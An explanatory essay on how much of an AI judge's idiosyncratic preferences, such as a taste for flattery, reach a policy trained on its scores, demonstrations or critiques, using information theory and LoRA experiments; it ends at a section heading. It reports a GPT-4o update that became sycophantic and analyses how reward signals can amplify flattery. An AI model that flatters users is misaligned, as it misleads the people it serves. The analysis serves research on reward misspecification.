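# How much of a judge's values reach the model it trains: scalar rewards compared with demonstrations and critiques

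## How a judge's feedback trains a model, and what a bit measures

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. In later stages, called post-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives better answers. Most post-training depends on feedback about which answers are good. People supplied that feedback at first, but other language models now supply much of it.

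In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The judge is the person or model that evaluates the policy's answers. A judge can score an answer, choose between two answers, write an answer for the policy to imitate, or write a critique of the policy's answer. Judges have preferences, and some of these may end up in the policy. One argument is that this matters little when the judge only gives scores, because a score carries about one bit of information per attempt. Assessing this argument requires knowing how each kind of feedback changes the model's weights and what a bit measures.

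### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a café and asks whether the numbers are correct. The plan mistakenly counts a monthly rent as if it were quarterly. The policy writes two answers. The plain answer points out the rent error and corrects the total. The flattering answer makes the same correction but opens by praising the user's business sense.

The developer wants the judge to reward correct, useful answers, and by that standard the two answers tie. But when answers tie, this judge picks the flattering one 55 times in 100.

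Flattery is a realistic example. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on post-training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward overpowered the main ones during training. The case shows that a liking for agreeable answers can pass into a model through ratings that contain no text. It doesn't show how well an individual judge's quirks would pass into a model, because the ratings came from a great many users.

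### What a verdict does to the weights

Most training on verdicts uses some version of the policy gradient. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training program changes the weights in proportion to a product:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer the policy wrote, θ stands for the weights, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that answer. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the answer scored than the policy's average on that prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

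The judge's opinion enters this update only through A, and everything else comes from the policy's own text. Many of these algorithms also give every token of an answer the same advantage, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course. If the flattering café answer wins, the praise, the rent correction and the commas all become more likely, so one update cannot reinforce the praise alone. Over thousands of prompts, training can still favor praise in particular, because the winning answers have praise in common while their other details vary.

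Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way of computing the advantage. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large model to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO does without that model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in the original experiments), scores them all, and standardizes the scores within the group:

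Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a slight preference. Suppose a group contains four correct answers to the café prompt, and the judge gives the two plain ones 0.80 and the two flattering ones 0.82. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the plain answers had scored zero and the flattering ones had scored one. Now suppose the group has one flattering answer at 0.82, two plain ones at 0.80 and one wrong answer at 0.10. The standard deviation rises to about 0.31, and the gap between the flattering and plain answers' advantages falls from 2 to less than 0.07. A slight preference therefore has the most effect once the policy has mastered the task and nothing else separates its answers. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard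 deviation, which would make the advantages in the all-correct group −0.01 and +0.01.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, by contrast, if all four correct answers pass, they receive the same score, and *RePO* (2025) points out that the advantage is then zero for the whole group. The judge's taste for flattery therefore has no effect on that prompt. It can matter only when praise turns a fail into a pass.

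Subtracting the group mean also removes any uniform leniency, so a judge that adds 0.1 to every score trains the same policy as one that does not.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy on pairs of answers, one preferred by a judge and one rejected. It is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to the judge's choices, then trained the policy against that model's scores. DPO skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy's weights directly to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The adjustment is larger when the policy favours the rejected answer more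 than its starting model did. The judge supplies the labels "preferred" and "rejected", and the answers normally come from the policy's starting model.

### The penalty for drifting

A policy trained only to maximize a score can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from that copy. The penalty is a coefficient, usually written β, times the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they give to the policy's answers. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

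With the penalty in place, the best achievable policy has a simple form, where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward, and the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Under this formula, a weak penalty can turn a judge's slight preference into a strong one in the policy. In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge that picks the flattering answer 55 times in 100 behaves as if flattery added about 0.2 to the reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either café answer. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the flattering one 55% of the time, matching the judge. With β at 0.1, it does so about 88% of the time, or at odds of about 7.4 to 1. Real training stops well short of this ideal and uses a limited sample of verdicts, so these figures describe the policy that optimization moves toward, not the one a given run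 would produce.

Many current recipes have no such penalty. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that GRPO implementations often set β to zero, and Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the same course, lists GLM-5 and recent Kimi models among those trained this way in 2026. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without the penalty, because the policy learns only from answers it was already likely to write.

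### Imitation and critique

In supervised fine-tuning, the judge writes its own answer to the café question, and the training program teaches the policy to reproduce it by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. *DeepSeekMath* describes this method, DPO and GRPO with one formula, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of some text by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they compute the coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1 and nobody scores the text, so the judge influences the policy only through the words it chooses.

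The source of the text matters a good deal here. If the judge opens its own answer with praise, the praise goes straight into the training data, even if the policy would never have written it. A verdict can only favour or disfavour what the policy already produces. *DeepSeekMath* has some evidence on this point from a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer to a mathematics problem correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts was correct. The training seems to have promoted good answers that were already within the model's range. That is one small model on one kind of task, and it does not show that verdicts can never lead a policy to something new. (In a related method, on-policy distillation, the policy writes the text and a teacher supplies a probability for every token.)

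Critiques train a model less directly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first complied. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful in its reply and to rewrite the reply to address that critique. They could repeat this cycle several times, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list. Finally, they fine-tuned a model on the original prompts and the final revisions, without the critiques.

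In that experiment the model criticised itself. Suppose instead that a separate judge comments on the plain answer in the café example, saying that the correction is right but the tone is cold, and that the user deserves some credit. The policy might then rewrite its answer with a compliment at the top, and training would raise the probability of every token in the rewritten version. The comment affects the weights only through the changes it caused in the revision, though one remark about tone can change many words. Other methods do show the model the critique during training.

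### What a bit measures

Information theory provides a unit for comparing these routes, the bit. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) applies information theory to reinforcement learning in general, and its definitions also apply here.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity as the average number of bits needed to identify its value. If the possible values have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict.

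Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains once the second is known: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Suppose a bag holds the fair coin and the biased one, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it once. The result has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but it removes only 0.15 bits of the uncertainty about which coin was drawn, because the rest of its entropy comes from the randomness of the toss itself. Each further toss adds a little less information on average, and the total can never exceed the 1 bit needed to tell two equally likely coins apart.

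A judge's verdict is like the result of a coin toss, and the judge's tastes are like the choice of which coin to toss. A verdict with two possible outcomes can carry at most one bit of information, and some of that information may not be about the judge.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q. The divergence from P to Q is the average of log₂(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Its value depends on their order. It is 0.53 bits from the biased coin to the fair one and 0.74 bits from the fair coin to the biased one. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes the divergence from the training text to the policy. This divergence is large when the judge's text contains something to which the policy assigns almost no probability, so fine-tuning pushes the policy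 to assign some probability to everything the judge writes, including compliments.

The data processing inequality applies to every route from judge to model. It states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If someone averages a coin's tosses and charts the result, the chart cannot reveal more about the coin than the tosses did. Similarly, a developer might collect 10,000 verdicts from a judge, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score a million new answers. Those scores contain no more information about the judge than the verdicts did. The same is true of the trained weights, as long as the verdicts are the only path from the judge to the policy.

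The inequality limits how much information about the judge reaches the policy, but it doesn't limit how much the policy's behaviour can change. When a weak penalty raises the rate of flattery from 55% to 88%, the policy acts more strongly on information the verdicts already contained, without learning anything more about the judge.

### Which tendencies count as values

Here, a judge's values are its stable tendencies to score some kinds of answers higher than others, whether or not it has feelings or beliefs. For example, the judge values praise if it scores answers containing praise higher across many prompts and on repeated readings. If it gives the café answer 0.82 today and 0.79 tomorrow for no discernible reason, the difference is noise.

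Some of these tendencies belong to the intended standard, which is what the developer asked the judge to reward. Spotting the rent error is one of them, and any competent judge should agree about it. Other tendencies are idiosyncratic, meaning they aren't part of the standard and another competent judge need not share them. Which tendencies are idiosyncratic depends on the instructions. If the developer had asked for an encouraging tone, a preference for mild praise would be part of the standard. In the running example, the developer asked only for correct and useful answers, so the judge's taste for flattery is idiosyncratic.

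Three quantities are easy to confuse when asking how much of the judge's taste for flattery the policy can acquire from verdicts, from imitating the judge's answers, or from its critiques. The first is the most information the feedback could carry about anything. The second is the part of that information that depends on the judge's taste for flattery rather than on whether the café's rent adds up. The third is how much more often the policy flatters its users after training.

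## The argument that a reward carries about one bit per episode

The argument that a reward carries about one bit per episode comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning that John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. They tested whether a developer can post-train a large model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Reinforcement learning needed very few added weights, as they had expected from estimating how much information it provides. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from every token, so the information in an episode grows with its length. In reinforcement learning, the model receives one reward at the end of the episode, which carries about the same amount of information however long the answer is. They estimated that with episodes of a few thousand tokens, reinforcement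 learning provides about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised fine-tuning.

One of their experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, which is about 7,000 words of plain text. They made the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits.

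The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar count in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits at most, and Ord estimates that a model late in pre-training still gains about 3 bits from each one. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before each verdict gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take a person an hour or more, a single attempt may run past a million tokens. Ord worried that reinforcement learning would improve models at the tasks developers chose, without the broad and often unplanned gains that came from pre-training. He also cautioned that the count is only an upper limit and that some bits are worth far more than others.

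*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) is a reply to Ord and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had made a similar argument and added that a model needs a reasonable pass rate from pre-training before it can learn much from verdicts. The essay accepts the count but tries to explain why reinforcement learning still produces large gains, sometimes in as few as ten steps. Its explanation is that the few bits all concern the task.

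These writers were discussing efficiency, not values. The verdicts they considered came mostly from programs that check a mathematical answer or run a software test, and such programs do not favor flattery. To apply the argument to a judge with preferences of its own, we have to ask instead how much the trained weights can reveal about the judge.

### The bound for a judge

Let J be the judge that supplied the verdicts. J is treated as an unknown because the developer could have used many different judges, including some that favor praise and others that favor brevity. The argument puts an upper limit on I(J; θ_N), the mutual information between the judge and the policy's weights after N episodes. This is how many bits someone could learn about the judge by studying the trained model.

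In each episode, the policy receives a prompt x and writes an answer y, the judge returns a verdict v, and the training program updates the weights. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights, the record of prompts, answers and verdicts, and random numbers unrelated to the judge. By the data processing inequality, the weights cannot contain more information about J than the starting weights and the record do. It is therefore enough to go through the record in order and sum the information about J that each entry adds to the entries before it.

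The prompt carries no information about the judge if the judge had no part in choosing it. The answer adds no new information either, because given the current weights and the prompt, only chance determines what the policy writes. For example, after 1,000 episodes the café policy may flatter its users more often, and someone reading its answers could guess that the judge likes flattery. But the policy picked up that habit from the first 1,000 verdicts, which are already in the record.

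That leaves the verdict, which cannot add more information than its own entropy. If there are m possible verdicts, the entropy is at most log₂ m. Adding up over all the episodes gives the bound:

I(J; θ_N) ≤ Σ H(vₜ | xₜ, yₜ, history) ≤ N · log₂ m

For pass-or-fail verdicts, m is 2, so the limit is N bits. The limit does not depend on the size of the policy or the length of its answers. Thinking Machines gives the same derivation for a single update, with an unknown reward function in place of the judge.

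Verdicts often carry less information than the limit allows. If a judge decides by tossing a coin, for example, each verdict has a full bit of entropy but contains no information about the judge's tastes. When the policy trains on a reward model's scores, N is the number of verdicts used to train that reward model, not the number of the policy's episodes.

### What the bound assumes

The derivation assumes that the judge influences the policy only through its verdicts. The judge must therefore not have chosen the prompts, written any text the policy trained on, or shaped the starting weights. Training pipelines can break each of these conditions.

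If one model both picks the prompts and grades the answers, its choice of one prompt out of 1,024 can convey 10 bits, ten times as much as the pass-or-fail verdict that follows. But dropping prompts on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, as many developers do, adds no information about the judge, because the verdicts already determine which prompts to drop. Letting the judge choose the best of eight saved versions of the policy adds at most 3 bits.

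Text written by the judge can carry much more information than its verdicts. Thinking Machines puts the typical loss of a language model at about 1 bit per token, which gives a rough ceiling on what the model can learn from each token of a demonstration. At that rate, a 500-token answer from the judge could carry as much information as 500 pass-or-fail verdicts. Many pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning. If the judge wrote 1,000 examples of this length for that stage, they could carry about 500,000 bits, more than all the verdicts in the 320,000-bit run.

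If the judge and the policy have a common history, the policy's starting weights already contain information about the judge. A developer may have trained the policy on the judge's output earlier, or built both from the same pre-trained model. The bound limits only the information that the verdicts add. In the extreme case, where the judge is a copy of the policy, the verdicts can add little about the judge.

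Thinking Machines also notes that the figure of one bit per episode may hold only for policy gradient methods. Algorithms that train a model to predict what its environment will do next could learn far more from each episode. Most of that extra information would be about the environment rather than the judge, unless the model also learned to predict the judge's written comments.

### How many bits a verdict carries

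A pass-or-fail verdict carries a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. Its entropy, H(p) for a pass rate of p, falls to 0.54 bits when one in eight or seven in eight attempts pass, and to 0.08 bits when 99 in 100 pass. If the policy always fails, the verdicts carry no information. At a steady pass rate of one in eight, the ceiling for the run of 320,000 attempts would fall to about 174,000 bits.

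Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, tested whether keeping the pass rate near one half speeds up training. They trained models on software-engineering tasks with eight attempts at each, and discarded any task on which all eight passed or all eight failed. In an ordinary run with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, this left only about 26 of the 64 groups of attempts in each batch. They then started new attempts partway through a successful one if most attempts at the task had failed, and partway through a failed one if most had passed. With this change, the model reached the ordinary run's best score in about half the time, although some of the speedup came from reusing old text instead of generating it again.

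Even H(p) overstates how much information a verdict carries. It measures the uncertainty of someone who knows the pass rate but hasn't read the answer, but the bound applies to someone who has read it. If a café answer misses the rent error, anyone who knows the standard can predict that it will fail, so the verdict gives them almost no new information.

Verdicts on several answers to the same prompt can also overlap. Suppose the judge checks only the final number, and eight attempts arrive at three different numbers. Either one of the three numbers is right or none is, which makes four possibilities. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that works through the proofs, points out that the eight verdicts together then carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits rather than 8. If the judge also has preferences about tone, it can pass one answer and fail another with the same number, so the limit returns to 8 bits.

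Other kinds of verdict have different ceilings:

| Verdict | Possible outcomes | Most bits per verdict | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best of eight answers | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Choice between two answers | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full ranking of eight answers | 40,320 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Ten yes-or-no rubric items, used separately | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
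| Pass or fail on each of 50 steps | 2⁵⁰ | 50 | 50 |

Eight answers can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 different orders, so one ranking carries at most log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. If the judge in the mathematics run had ranked the 320,000 attempts in groups of eight instead of passing or failing each one, its rankings could have carried at most about 612,000 bits.

Only the information that the training program uses can affect the policy. If a judge answers ten yes-or-no rubric questions and the program adds up the results, the policy receives one of 11 possible totals, which carries at most 3.5 bits. If each answer is an independent coin flip, the total carries only 2.7 bits, because middling totals are more common than extreme ones. Scores on a ten-point scale can be similarly uneven. If a judge gives a 7 half the time, a 6 a quarter of the time and an 8 a quarter of the time, each score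 carries 1.5 bits, less than half the maximum for that scale.

A reward with more than two possible values can carry more than one bit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. If the judge's score for the same answer changes from day to day, as the café judge's does, the later decimal places are mostly noise.

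Per-step verdicts make a bigger difference, because the maximum information they can carry grows with the length of the answer. *sft v rl* summarizes the online debate that followed *LoRA Without Regret*, in which the researcher Susan Zhang made this point. She argued that the bit count is low because the model gets a single verdict at the end, which is a design choice rather than a limit of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation goes further by giving feedback on every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* recommends it partly because ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per episode.

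### Why a long gradient adds nothing

One objection in the same debate is that the update seems too large to contain only one bit. When a model with 8 billion weights learns from a verdict, the training program changes up to 8 billion numbers.

The judge supplies only the advantage, a single number. Once the policy has written its café answer, anyone with a copy of the weights can compute the gradient before the judge reads the answer. A pass then moves the weights in one direction along the gradient and a fail moves them in the opposite direction, so the verdict selects one of two possible updates, each 8 billion numbers long. Pass-or-fail verdicts on a group of eight answers select one of at most 256 possible updates, which takes at most 8 bits.

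Rishabh Agarwal, another researcher in the debate, pointed out that a pass should change the weights more on a problem the policy solves once in a million attempts than on one it solves once in ten. The rarer pass does carry more information, about 20 bits. But the policy needs a million attempts on average to get it, and each expected failure carries almost no information, so the average is about 0.00002 bits per attempt. The one-bit limit applies to that average, and a single surprising verdict can exceed it.

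### Tests with very small updates

If verdicts supply few bits, a small update should have room for everything the policy learns from them. Researchers have tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and training changes only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 1 LoRA trains only one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers.

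Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. With the best learning rate for each method, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. A rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million trained parameters, almost ten times the number of bits in the verdicts. With Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, the training curves for different LoRA ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical.

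The pattern was different in supervised fine-tuning, where LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind on larger ones. The lower the rank, the sooner it fell behind. One would expect this if the text contained more information than a small update could hold.

These experiments used automatic checks of correctness, but there is also some evidence from preference-based verdicts. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of LoRA, describes an experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning when researchers trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

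Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the size of the update down much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the formula

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original weight matrix and describe the main directions in which it acts. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training changes only the coefficients v₁ to v_u, which all the model's layers can share, so the whole update can be reduced to a single trained number.

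Before training on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76% of the test problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. On six benchmarks, most of them harder, reinforcement learning with 196 parameters achieved 87% of the improvement that full fine-tuning produced.

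The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain. Elsewhere, the same work reports a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure taken from earlier research, and training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points to that. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also varies the source of the text along with the amount of information, because the model trained on its own answers in reinforcement learning but on solutions from other sources in supervised fine-tuning. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the amount of information in it.

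The result also depends heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues repeated the test on ten models. Training four parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a harder set of problems by 6.9 points, compared with 28.5 points for ordinary LoRA with 81 million parameters. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, training four or fewer parameters added at most 1.9 points.

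Kulkarni and colleagues also trained models without gradients. Their search program sets the parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model then solves, and uses the counts so far to choose the next values. Averaged over four models, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 answers, while GRPO used about 101,000. Two thousand answers give about eight counts between 0 and 256, which together carry at most about 64 bits. The answers affect the weights only through these counts, so the search learned no more than that from the verdicts.

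However, GRPO was a weak baseline here, since it had improved these models by only about one point on average. The search also had an advantage because it could optimize the exact measure used in the comparison, accuracy when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

A different line of evidence comes from compressing the update after training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wanted to guarantee that a trained model would do well on new problems. Their guarantee rests on the length of the update's description. Only a few updates have short descriptions, so if one of those scores well on a large set of training problems, luck is an unlikely explanation. Leaving out some small terms, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems is the accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty:

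penalty ≈ √(C · ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the length of the description in bits and m is the number of training problems. An update of 3 million 16-bit numbers, tested on about 456,000 problems, would have a penalty of some 600 percentage points and so guarantee nothing.

To get a shorter description, they first trained a teacher model by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then used on-policy distillation to train a student with TinyLoRA, which had 3,984 trainable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting updates ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for database queries, all less than a kilobyte. The mathematics update took 7,726 bits, with a penalty of about 8 points. The students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's.

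Each teacher had received about 102,000 verdicts, so most of the improvement fitted into less than a tenth as many bits. But when the researchers trained the small student by reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average.

### What "information-dense" means

Morris and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes "more information-dense updates" than supervised fine-tuning. The same work also puts the useful information from k pass-or-fail verdicts at no more than k bits, in line with the one-bit argument. These claims are compatible because the bound counts the bits that arrive from the judge, while density refers to how much each bit stored in the update improves performance. With the same update size of 208 bits (13 parameters of 16 bits each), performance improved by 15 points under reinforcement learning and 7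 under supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that verdicts help separate what matters from what doesn't. If the café policy imitates a written answer, it has to learn the rent correction along with the word choice, punctuation and sentence order, since nothing in the text marks the correction as the important part. If it learns from verdicts, details that vary at random among the winning answers cancel out, so a small update can hold the correction without storing those details.

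The same process can also pick up the judge's tastes, because the café judge's rewards also correlate with praise, though less strongly than with the rent correction. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes the reward as almost pure signal, but it sets aside misspecified rewards, which are what a judge with idiosyncratic values gives.

None of the tests with tiny updates measured how much of the signal reflected the judge's own values. The TinyLoRA experiments rewarded answers that matched the correct one, so the verdicts had no idiosyncratic values to pass on. If training changed only 13 numbers, the model cannot have gained more than 208 bits about its judge, however many verdicts it received. But the size of an update doesn't show what the model learned. Morris and colleagues suggest that so few parameters were enough because the model already had the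 knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Flattery is also a matter of style, and an update that adds compliments might need no more parameters than one that improves arithmetic. To measure how much a model learns about its judge, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different judges and test how reliably they can match each copy to its judge.

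## How many bits it takes to specify a value

The mathematics run described earlier supplied at most 320,000 bits. That limit restricts what a judge can pass on only if the judge's values take more bits than that to describe. The one-bit argument is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the description's length, which depends on what the policy has already learned.

### Description length relative to a model

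Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which item on a list is the right one, and both know in advance how likely each item is. The most efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item with probability p, so likely items get short codewords and unlikely items get long ones. If the list has a million equally likely items, each one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no questions that each halve the list are enough to find the item.

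Now let the items be dispositions that a pretrained model could adopt. The model has learned from text by flatterers, pedants, salespeople and many others, and it can imitate all of them. A disposition's prior probability is the probability the model gives it before any feedback from the judge. If flattery has a prior of one in a million, specifying it takes about 20 bits. The mathematics run could supply 16,000 times as many, or about 320,000 bits. Even if only one bit in 10,000 concerned the judge's tastes, that would leave about 32 bits, more than the 20 needed to specify flattery.

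This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact prior, because the number of bits needed grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. A disposition with a prior of one in a billion takes 30 bits to specify, and one with a prior of one in 10¹⁰⁰ takes 332.

It depends a great deal on pretraining, however. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much pretraining shortens the description of a task. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model's weights:

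C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P with θ) ≥ δ

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the weights and P the program. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of added weights. When the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was randomly initialized, no program tested scored above 1.1% on grade-school mathematics problems. With the pretrained version, the best program scored 67.6%. The larger Olmo 3 32B scored below 30% on its own, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised its score to 72.2%.

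Post-training shortened the descriptions further. The pretrained 7B model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while for the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. The post-training data included the training problems for this benchmark, which may explain part of the drop. Similarly, turning a model into a flatterer may take fewer bits if its developer has already trained it to be agreeable.

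### Why the prior is hard to measure

Sampling many answers and counting the flattering ones is not enough to estimate the prior, because two models with the same rate of flattery can differ tenfold in how many bits it takes to specify a flattering conversation. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is flattering. The model might play a consistent flatterer in one conversation out of 1,000. Specifying ten flattering answers in a row then takes about 10 bits, because the only thing to specify is which character is speaking. Alternatively, each answer might have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being flattering, in which case specifying the same ten answers takes about 100 bits.

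Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, estimated priors for whole characters. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers from a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They modelled its behaviour with Bayes' rule:

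log odds of the persona = log prior odds + log evidence from the examples

In this model, adding examples increases the evidence, while adding a fixed direction to the language model's internal activations changes the prior odds. The fitted model predicted held-out answers with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

Using such an estimate to work out how much training is needed to instil a value requires further assumptions. Bigelow and colleagues' model divides all behaviour into the persona and everything else, so the prior depends on where one draws that line. Their model also describes how a language model responds to a prompt, and a disposition that is easy to prompt may not be equally easy to train. Finally, post-training can suppress a persona in ordinary conversation without removing the language model's ability to imitate it.

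A model's current behaviour can also be a poor guide to how it will respond to training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) of an OLMo model. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

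An upper limit on the number of bits needed to specify a value is easier to get than the prior itself. The instruction "Open every answer by praising the user's judgment" takes 400 bits as plain text. If a model follows it reliably, specifying flattery for that model takes at most about 400 bits, plus a little code to insert the instruction. The true figure could be much lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also get only upper bounds from the programs they find, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general.

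Even if we could measure description length perfectly, a short description might still be hard to find through training. The 20-bit figure assumes that each verdict rules out as many alternatives as possible, but real verdicts rule out far fewer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the data or computation used to find it.

### Tilting a model and copying a judge

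The examples so far involve tilting, which means making a model more likely to act on a disposition it can already express. Tilting requires little information because the feedback only has to indicate which disposition to strengthen and by how much. If picking out flattery takes 20 bits and choosing one of 16 strengths takes 4, the total is 24 bits.

Copying a whole judge takes many more bits. The café judge trades praise against accuracy, brevity, caution and everything else it values, at rates that may vary with the situation. Suppose it weighs 100 features of an answer, and each weight is recorded as one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. If the features act independently, all the weights together take 400 bits. If every pair of features also interacts, so that praise counts for more in a short answer than in a long one, the 4,950 pairs add 19,800 bits. If every group of three interacts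 as well, the 161,700 triples add about 647,000 bits, twice what the mathematics run could supply.

The bound therefore easily allows a tilt toward flattery but could rule out an exact copy of a complicated judge. These totals assume that the policy starts with no information about the judge's weights. If most of the weights can be predicted from the policy's training data, because the judge's trade-offs resemble those of people in that data, the copy takes fewer bits.

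### An argument that safe objectives are very long

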